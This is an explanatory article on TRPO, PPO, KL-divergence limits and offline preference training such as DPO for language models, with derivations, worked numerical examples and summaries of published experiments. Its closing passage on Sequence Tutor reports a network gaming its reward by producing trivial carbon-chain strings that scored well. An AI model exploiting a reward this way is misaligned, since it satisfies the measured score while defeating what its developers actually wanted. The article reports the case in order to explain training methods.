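# Trust-region policy optimisation and offline preference training for language models

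## The ideas needed: policies, preference data, rewards and KL divergence

Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. TRPO improves the system's behaviour in a series of steps and keeps each step small enough that, in theory, the behaviour cannot get worse. A simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017), became the usual algorithm for training language models on human judgements of their answers. In addition to limiting each step, this training applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version it started from.

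A family of simpler, offline methods appeared from 2023. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on a dataset fixed in advance and draws no new answers from the model during training. Its loss function includes the penalty for departing from the starting model but does not limit the size of each update. Researchers have since studied how much this simplification worsens results, and why. Following the argument requires only a few ideas, most of them older than language models.

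### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the available ones. A language model already fits this description. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the end of the old state to form the new one.

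The probability of a whole response is then the product of its token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give in effect:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and a hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about two in ten billion. The formulas in this field therefore nearly always use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

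Text generation is simpler than most reinforcement-learning problems because each action fully determines the next state, and the reward usually comes only once, after the last token. *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets the problem up this way, with a reward of zero at every token before the end. Some work instead treats the complete response as a single action, so an episode lasts one step. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes this response-level view from the token-level view described above. Both views correctly describe the same model, and the choice mainly affects where a method applies its limits. PPO works token by token, whereas DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses.

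### From pretraining to preference training

Training has four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same with example responses to prompts, and the loss is the negative log-probability of each response. In preference collection, people or an automatic substitute compare several responses to the same prompt. In preference training, the developers adjust the model to produce more responses like those the judges chose.

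*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the pattern for this sequence. OpenAI started from its pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. It used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the comparisons, then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Most of the responses the contractors compared came from the supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO.

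Preference judgments do not have to come from people. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an existing reward model to score several responses to each open-ended request, then paired the highest-scoring response, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. For mathematics, it paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. If the answers to a prompt were all correct or all incorrect, the prompt yielded no pair and was left out of that training step.

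### From comparisons to a reward

Human comparisons are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a rule that reads each comparison as the plain truth about two responses would be wrong rather often. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, treats the outcome as a matter of probability instead. It assigns each response a single number r, its reward, and makes the chance that a judge picks one response over another depend on the difference between their rewards:

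P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. This is a strong assumption. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one, but real people may not be this consistent, especially when a dataset combines comparisons from many people.

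A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a different final layer, that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs the number r. Its loss follows from the Bradley-Terry formula by maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

L = −E[ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ]

where E stands for the average over the preference pairs. A pair on which the network is undecided contributes a loss of 0.693. A lead of 2 for the chosen response brings this down to 0.127, and a lead of 2 for the rejected one raises it to 2.127. However wide the lead, the loss never quite reaches zero, so a pair keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The push does weaken. It is proportional to 1 − σ(lead), which is 0.5 at a tie and 0.12 at a lead of 2.

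This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. OpenAI had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Its contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. In a separate test, OpenAI trained reward models on four of five groups of contractors. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

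### Return, value, advantage and the policy gradient

With a reward in hand, from a reward model or from an automatic check, reinforcement learning needs four more quantities. The return is the sum of the rewards from step t to the last step T:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1, as is usual for tasks that might never end. Language model responses end, so work on them commonly leaves out the discount, and the return is then just the score of the finished response.

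The value of a state is the average return when the policy carries on from there:

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s ]

The advantage of an action compares it with that average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the average return when the policy takes action a now and then continues as usual. Suppose a model is halfway through a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and has two possible next tokens. It picks one with probability 0.75 and then succeeds 70% of the time; it picks the other with probability 0.25 and succeeds 30% of the time. The value of the state is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.3. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, advantages always average to zero.

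The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ raises the average return J(θ) fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes the token aₜ more probable in the state sₜ. The update follows this direction when the advantage is positive and reverses it when the advantage is negative. In practice, developers estimate the gradient by averaging over a batch of sampled responses. The oldest such method, REINFORCE, uses the score of the whole response in place of the advantage. Its estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since a response that scores 0.9 where 0.95 is typical is still made more probable. Subtracting a baseline, such as the value of the state, from the score reduces the noise. This doesn't change the average because the probabilities of all tokens sum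 to one, so their changes cancel.

The average in this formula is over responses sampled from the policy with its current parameters. A single update changes those parameters, so responses sampled before the update come from a slightly different policy than the current one.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

Training methods differ in how soon they replace such a batch. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with s, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates responses. Online training has s = 1, so every update uses responses from the current policy. Semi-online training refreshes the copy less often, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried s values of 5, 10 and 100. Offline training never refreshes it, so s is infinite. PPO is close to online, since it usually makes several updates on a batch before generating the next. Some developers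 run DPO in rounds, generating new responses from the latest model after each full pass over the data, which makes it semi-online with a large s.

Offline data need not come from the model being trained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that ready-made preference datasets contain responses from various other models, so there can be a gap between the data and the policy before the first update, and it can widen afterwards.

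Offline training is attractive largely because it saves time. A model must generate a response one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response in a single pass, which Han and Hu describe as typically much faster. Offline methods need only the single pass because they train on existing responses.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A change in the parameters says little about how far a model has moved, because a small change in some of them can alter its output greatly and a large change in others hardly at all. TRPO and its successors therefore compare the probabilities that two policies assign. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two sets of probabilities, taken under the first:

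KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a choice between two tokens, to which one policy gives the probabilities p = (0.5, 0.5) and another q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.511 nats

while KL(q ‖ p) is 0.368 nats. The order matters, and the gap between the two orders can become extreme. As q moves on towards (1, 0), KL(q ‖ p) never exceeds 0.693, but KL(p ‖ q) grows without bound, because p still gives half its weight to a token that q has all but ruled out. A KL penalty can thus be mild or severe towards a policy that abandons half of its former answers, depending on which policy stands first.

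Total variation distance has no such asymmetry. It is half the summed absolute difference,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

and equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.4. It also has a direct meaning for performance: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards under p and q differ by at most 0.4. (Some authors omit the factor of one half, which doubles every figure.)

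So total variation limits how much a change of policy can matter, whereas KL is the more convenient to work with, being an average of log-probabilities. Pinsker's inequality connects them. Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, give it in two equivalent forms, which in the present notation are

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2) and KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2 TV(p, q)²

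In the example, a KL of 0.511 nats limits the total variation to at most 0.505, and a KL of 0.368 nats limits it to at most 0.429. The true value, 0.4, is below both limits. Equivalently, a total variation of 0.4 requires a KL of at least 0.32 nats in either order, and both KL values exceed that.

Total variation can never exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2 nats, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. A KL of 2 nats is large for a single token but not for a whole response, because the KL between two policies' distributions over responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token. For example, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

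### Two distances

KL divergence and total variation can compare any two policies. Two comparisons are central to this subject, and both involve the policy in training, π_θ.

The distance from the rollout policy compares the policy being trained with π_old, the version that generated the responses now in use. It measures how far the current update has moved the policy, and so how out of date the batch has become. It falls to roughly zero whenever the developers update π_old to the current parameters. It may not reach exactly zero because large training systems often generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Han and Hu note that the two can give different token probabilities from identical parameters.

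The distance from the reference policy, π_ref, measures how far training has moved the policy in total. π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Sampling new responses does not reset this distance.

The two-token example shows how differently they behave. Let the reference policy be (0.5, 0.5), and let each of four updates move 0.1 of probability to the first token, with fresh responses before every update:

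| Update | Policy afterwards | KL from the rollout policy (nats) | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.193 |
| 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.037 | 0.368 |

Unlike lengths, KL divergences do not add up along a path. Each of the four updates moves the policy by at most 0.037 nats, but the final policy is 0.368 nats from the initial one, more than three times the sum of the four steps.

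The two distances are easy to confuse in the formulas because both enter as a ratio with the current policy's probability in the numerator, but their denominators differ. In the losses that Lanchantin and colleagues present side by side, the loss for GRPO, a relative of PPO, divides by the probability under π_old, while the DPO loss divides by the probability under π_ref.

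## Trust regions in reinforcement learning: TRPO and PPO, 2002 to 2017

Researchers developed the limit on each update in work on simulated robots and games, well before anyone trained a language model this way. The limit is useful because a batch of experience is informative only about policies similar to the one that produced it. The batch records the results of the actions the old policy usually takes in the states it usually reaches. A very different policy reaches other states, for which the batch has few or no samples. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values give a good estimate of another's performance when the two visit similar states, which they do if the policies are similar.

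Ignoring the condition can make a policy much worse. A greedy update replaces the policy with one that always takes the action of highest estimated value. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, repeated an earlier experiment with greedy updates on Tetris. Scores rose impressively and then fell drastically, and he could not explain the fall. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, scale returns to lie between 0 and the maximum reward R, and cite a guarantee that a greedy update loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and e the largest error in the estimated values. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this bound is 1.98, almost twice the range of possible performance.

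### The performance-difference identity and the surrogate

Kakade and Langford also proved an exact formula for the difference between any two policies. Write J(π) for the average discounted return of the old policy π, and π̃ for the new one. Then

J(π̃) = J(π) + E_π̃[ Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The new policy chooses the actions and so determines the states, but the advantages are those of the old policy. The proof uses the fact that, on average, A_π(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). In the discounted sum of these terms, every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus V_π(s₀), and the average of V_π(s₀) is J(π).

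Grouping the sum by state shows where the trouble lies:

J(π̃) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ_π̃(s) Σₐ π̃(a | s) A_π(s, a)

Here ρ_π̃(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state s. Measuring it requires running the new policy, but the aim is to choose that policy before running it. The surrogate objective, L_π(π̃), therefore replaces ρ_π̃ with the old policy's visits, ρ_π, and can be estimated from a batch of samples from the old policy.

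At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return. A small enough step that improves one therefore improves the other, but this doesn't establish how small the step must be. A toy example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either the answer or a filler word, and scores 1 if the answer appears exactly once. The policy cannot condition on its first token, and it gives the answer with the same probability p both times. Its true average score is 2p(1 − p). With a batch sampled at p = 0.1, the surrogate is 0.18 + 1.6(p − 0.1).

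| New p | Total variation from the old policy | True score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |

In the old batch, 90% of second tokens followed a filler word, after which the answer is the right choice. As p rises, the second token more often follows an answer, and repeating the answer scores nothing. The surrogate still uses the old 90%. Maximising it gives a predicted score of 1.62, above the highest possible score of 1, for a policy that always fails. The error in this example is exactly twice the squared total variation, so it is negligible for small steps but severe for large ones.

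### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy was to move only part of the way towards the greedy policy π′:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

For such mixtures they derived a lower bound on the new policy's performance. In a slightly weaker but simpler form it is

J(π_new) ≥ L_π(π_new) − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. The surrogate's gain grows in proportion to α and the deduction in proportion to α², so for small α the gain wins whenever π′ has a positive advantage on average over the states the old policy visits. It need not be better in every state, which is what a full greedy step would require.

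Conservative policy iteration turns this into a loop. It finds an approximately greedy policy, estimates its average advantage from samples and stops if the advantage is small. Otherwise, it mixes a little of the greedy policy into the current one and starts again. Kakade and Langford recommend setting α to (1 − γ) times the average advantage, divided by 4R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an average advantage of 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the updated policy follows the greedy one about once in 4,000 steps. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the loop stops at an advantage of around 0.1, it needs at most 7,200 greedy policies, however many states the problem has. The analysis assumes that episodes can start from a chosen distribution of states, so that the agent sees states its own policy would rarely reach.

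The mixtures are hard to use with neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their action probabilities, so an exact mixture requires keeping every network in it. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that, more than twenty years later, there were still no versions of conservative policy iteration that use function approximation and keep the guarantee at every step.

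### TRPO's bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the restriction to mixtures. Their Theorem 1 covers any two policies. Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

J(π_new) ≥ L_π(π_new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses coupling, which means running both policies from the same random numbers. If the policies differ by at most α in total variation, they can be coupled so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. Two runs that have agreed on every action so far are in the same state, so the surrogate has no error there. An error at step t therefore requires an earlier disagreement, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, or roughly tα when α is small.

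That supplies one factor of α, and the other comes from the size of the error. The old policy's advantages average to zero under its own choices, so the new policy's average advantage can differ from zero only because it sometimes chooses differently. In any state, this average is at most 2αε in magnitude. The two runs may be in different states with averages of opposite sign, so the error is at most 4αε. Multiplying this by the probability of an earlier disagreement and adding up the discounted steps gives the deduction in the theorem.

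Since TV² ≤ KL, the KL divergence can replace the squared total variation:

J(π_new) ≥ L_π(π_new) − C · KL_max(π, π_new), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state, with the old policy first. (Pinsker's inequality, which is stronger, would halve C.)

An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. Call the right-hand side M(π_new). At the old policy the KL term is zero and the surrogate equals the true return, so M(π) = J(π). The old policy is itself one of the candidates, and the maximum over all candidates is at least as high as the value at any one of them. Hence

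J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π) = J(π)

The argument assumes exact advantages and an exact maximisation, and neither is available when all one has is a batch of samples.

It also has a price in speed. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1,

C = 4 × 1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600

If an update changes the policy by total variation α in every state, the surrogate can gain at most 2α per step, or 200α over an effective 100 steps. The penalty is 39,600 per nat of KL divergence, so it cancels even this maximum gain at about 0.000013 nats. A larger step has no guarantee of improvement, regardless of the data in the batch. Training with steps this small would take impractically long.

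### Two departures from the theory

Schulman and colleagues dealt with this by dropping the penalty that the theory supports. A smaller penalty coefficient would have allowed longer steps, but they found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, and the policies within that limit form the trust region. Their experiments used a δ of 0.01, nearly 800 times the break-even figure above.

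They also replaced the maximum KL by an average. A limit on the maximum is a separate constraint for every state, which is hard to estimate and to optimise. TRPO limits the average KL over the states in the batch, so the policy may change a great deal in a few states if it changes little in the rest. The problem it solves is

maximise E[ (π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · A(s, a) ] subject to E[ KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)) ] ≤ δ

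The ratio corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions, so an action that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double.

The proof covers neither replacement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) later recovered part of it with a bound that uses the average divergence. The bound implies that a trust-region step can lower the return by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. This justifies using the average in principle, but the bound is too large to be useful, so the case for TRPO as people run it has to rest on experiments. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted loss is 1,400, while no return can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

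### The algorithm, step by step

Each iteration starts with sampling. In the single-path version, the old policy runs from start to finish several times, and the value of each action is estimated as the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The vine version returns to selected states along these runs, tries several actions from each state and continues for a short while after each action. Using the same random numbers for all these short runs removes much of the noise from the comparison between actions. The vine version gives much better advantage estimates from the same number of value samples, but it needs many more simulator calls. It also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, so only the single-path version can be used on a physical robot.

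Next comes g, the gradient of the surrogate at the old parameters. Following g directly would ignore how strongly each parameter affects the policy. TRPO therefore approximates the KL divergence for a small parameter change Δ by

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entries describe how quickly the action probabilities respond to the parameters. Take a choice between two actions, governed by one parameter, the log-odds. When the first action has probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 a budget of 0.01 nats allows the log-odds to change by 0.28, and at p = 0.99, where the same change in the parameter hardly alters the policy, it allows 1.42.

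Under this approximation the best direction is F⁻¹g. Computing it directly is impractical for a large network. The Atari policies had 33,500 parameters, so F would have had more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method solves Fx = g by successive approximation and needs only the products of F with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found ten rounds sufficient. Ten such products per update would still take over 90% of the computation, so they calculated them on a tenth of the data, and the ten together then added only about as much computation as one more gradient.

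TRPO sets the step length from the KL budget δ by multiplying the direction x by √(2δ / xᵀFx). Because the step is computed from approximations of the surrogate and the KL, a line search then checks it against the actual quantities and shortens it until the surrogate improves and the KL is within δ. In the two-action example, moving down from p = 0.99 by the permitted 1.42 produces a KL of 0.017 nats instead of 0.01. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps so large that performance collapsed.

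### The natural policy gradient

Kakade had already proposed the direction F⁻¹g in 2001 as the natural policy gradient, because the ordinary gradient depends on an arbitrary choice of units for the parameters. Rescaling one parameter by a factor of ten changes the direction of the ordinary gradient, although the available policies stay the same. The natural gradient avoids this problem because the Fisher matrix measures distance between the policies themselves. Kakade also proved that the natural gradient moves towards the action that looks best, whereas the ordinary gradient moves towards any action that looks better than average.

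In one of his examples, an agent could be in either of two states, and the ordinary gradient made it spend more and more time in the one it already knew. The share of time it spent in the other, more rewarding state fell from 0.2 to one in ten million before it recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy ten million times faster. On Tetris, the natural gradient learned somewhat more slowly than the greedy updates but did not collapse, while the ordinary gradient did particularly poorly. He noted that adding a line search would guarantee improvement.

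TRPO differs from the natural gradient mainly in how it sets the step length. The natural gradient multiplies F⁻¹g by a constant chosen in advance, so the KL varies from one update to the next. TRPO instead chooses the multiplier at each update to keep the KL fixed. The framework also includes older methods. Limiting the Euclidean distance between parameters instead of the KL gives the plain policy gradient, and removing the limit gives greedy policy iteration.

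### TRPO's experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested whether that one difference mattered. They trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, using networks of 364 to 8,206 parameters, and added the easier task of balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each method five times per task. Both versions of TRPO solved all four problems. The natural gradient did well on the pole and the swimmer but never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best step size from a sweep. This comparison is the most informative because the two algorithms share a search direction but set the step differently. Two methods that search without gradients, the cross-entropy method and covariance matrix adaptation, did poorly on the larger problems.

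The evidence for limiting the average KL instead of the maximum is weaker. Limiting the maximum slowed learning slightly and gave similar final results, but Schulman and colleagues could test it only on the pole task, where the policy had six parameters.

For the Atari games, the policy received raw screen images. Training took 500 iterations, or about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The comparison included deep Q-learning, which learns action values, and UCC-I, which trains a network to imitate a planner that searches ahead in the game.

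| Game | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,425.2 | 859.5 | 4,092 | 5,702 |
| Breakout | 10.8 | 34.2 | 168.0 | 380 |
| Enduro | 534.6 | 430.8 | 470 | 741 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 | 1,952 | 20,025 |
| Seaquest | 1,908.6 | 788.4 | 1,705 | 2,995 |
| Space Invaders | 568.4 | 450.2 | 581 | 692 |

The better TRPO version beat deep Q-learning in four of the seven games, and UCC-I scored highest in all seven. Schulman and colleagues ran TRPO only once per game and acknowledged that results varied substantially between runs, so differences such as the gap between its two versions on Q*bert may be due to chance. The scores still show that one general method could learn both to walk and to play games from images, which was Schulman and colleagues' main claim about them.

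### PPO: the same aim with ordinary gradient steps

TRPO solves a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient and hard to apply at large scale. It also does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a similarly reliable method that used only ordinary gradients.

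They also wanted to use each batch more than once. Taking many plain gradient steps on the same batch often changes the policy destructively, for the reason the toy example illustrates: nothing in the surrogate discourages a large move. PPO changes the objective so that large moves stop paying. Let rₜ(θ) be the ratio π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) (a ratio here and no longer a reward), which is 1 before the first step. The clipped objective is

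L_CLIP(θ) = E[ min( rₜ(θ) Aₜ, clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common value for ε is 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. TRPO's bound also uses the symbol ε, but there it stands for the largest advantage.

If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the action's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, and then it is flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. It then selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake. For advantages of +2 and −2, the four cases outside the range are:

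| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the probability |

PPO's clipped objective is never greater than the unclipped surrogate, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. It bounds only the surrogate, which may itself overestimate the true return, whereas TRPO's theorem gives a bound on the true return.

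At the start of each update every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't change the first gradient step and takes effect only in the steps that follow. In the robot experiments, PPO collected 2,048 timesteps and went through them ten times in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch. On the hopping task, the first such update moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

The same work introduced a second version, which goes back to the penalty. It maximises

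E[ rₜ(θ) Aₜ − β KL(π_old(· | sₜ) ‖ π_θ(· | sₜ)) ]

and adjusts β after every update. If the measured KL is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves, and if it is above 1.5 times the target, β doubles. For a target of 0.01 nats the thresholds are 0.0067 and 0.015. Some updates overshoot the target, but the coefficient soon catches up. This β charges for distance from the rollout policy and so serves as a trust region. It should not be confused with the β of the reference penalty in language-model training.

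### PPO's results

Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with one million timesteps of training and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Objective | Average scores for the settings tried |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.70 |
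| Adaptive KL penalty, target 0.003 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty, β = 0.3 / 1 / 3 / 10 | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.69 |

Every kind of limit scored far higher than no limit, although the negative average in the first row is due to a single task, in which the version without a limit did much worse than a random policy. Clipping's advantage over a KL penalty is smaller and depends on the setting. At ε = 0.3, clipping scored below the best adaptive penalty. With only three runs per task, the 0.08 difference between the best clipping and penalty settings is at most weak evidence that clipping is better.

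PPO with ε = 0.2 also outperformed tuned versions of TRPO and several other methods on almost all of these tasks. On 49 Atari games it was compared with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated one that reuses old data, but not with TRPO. PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one when measured by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. When measured by the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. PPO's simplicity probably contributed as much to its popularity as its scores did, since it required changing only a few lines of an existing policy-gradient program. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms for learning from a policy's own fresh samples.

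### What clipping gave up

TRPO measures the KL divergence of every proposed step and shortens the step if the divergence is too large. The clipped version of PPO has no such check. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside a set range, but the ratio can still leave that range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) concluded that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and proposed changes to the clipping function to address both problems.

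The structure of the objective explains this. Once the ratio for an action with positive advantage has passed 1.2, that action's term has zero gradient and does not pull the ratio back towards the range. All actions depend on the same network parameters, so gradient steps for the rest of the batch can push the ratio further out. Actions that never came up in the batch have no term in the objective. Suppose an old policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, the only ratio in the objective is 1, yet the KL divergence from the old policy is 1.78 nats, 178 times TRPO's limit.

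Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a different fault, which would remain even if every ratio stayed within the range. A limit on ratios lets the probabilities of likely actions change much more than those of unlikely ones. With ε = 0.2, an action of probability 0.6 may rise to 0.72, but an action of probability 0.01 may rise only to 0.012. A KL limit allows the rare action a far larger relative change, because that action contributes so little to the average.

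Wang and colleagues analysed an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and −50 and whose initial probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In a simplified version of PPO that moves each sampled action's probability exactly to its limit, the expected probability of the best action falls from 0.2 to 0.176 after one update and to about 0.001 after six. The second-best action is sampled more often and gains more probability each time, which reduces the probability of the best. In repeated trials on this problem and a continuous one, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action. They addressed this by widening the clipping range for unlikely actions as far as a KL limit permits. The problem became more important once developers used PPO on language models, because most tokens in a model's vocabulary are improbable at any given point.

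## Language models and the penalty for leaving a reference policy, 2017 to 2022

Even when each update is limited, a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of updates. This does no harm for a simulated robot that starts with random movements, because its starting policy has nothing worth keeping. But a language model enters reinforcement learning with most of its grammar and knowledge already in place, and the reward measures only part of what makes a text good. Training can therefore raise the reward while damaging qualities it doesn't measure. To prevent this, researchers added a second limit, on the policy's distance from the starting model.

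### Sequence Tutor

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, final version 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then trained the network further with a reward based on a textbook's rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. Because they regarded these rules as an incomplete description of good music, they also penalised the network for departing from a frozen copy of the original.

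The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Their objective was

L(q) = E_q[ r(τ) ] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

where τ is a whole sequence, p the frozen network's distribution and q that of the network in training. A larger c gives the prior more weight. They optimised this with variants of Q-learning and not with TRPO or PPO.

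A network trained on the music rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions. All three penalised variants stayed above that level and almost eliminated the repeated notes. Listeners also preferred their melodies to the original network's. But the listening test left out the network trained on the rules alone, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributed to the improvement.

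A second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, exposed a weakness. The network learned to score well with trivial strings, such as long chains of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to add rules against them. The final version produced more valid molecules (35.8% against 30.3%), but they were simpler and scored lower on one measure of drug-likeness, even though the reward included that measure. Part of the explanation was that carbon was already highly likely under the original network, and a penalty for leaving a reference policy does little to prevent exploits that are already likely under that policy.

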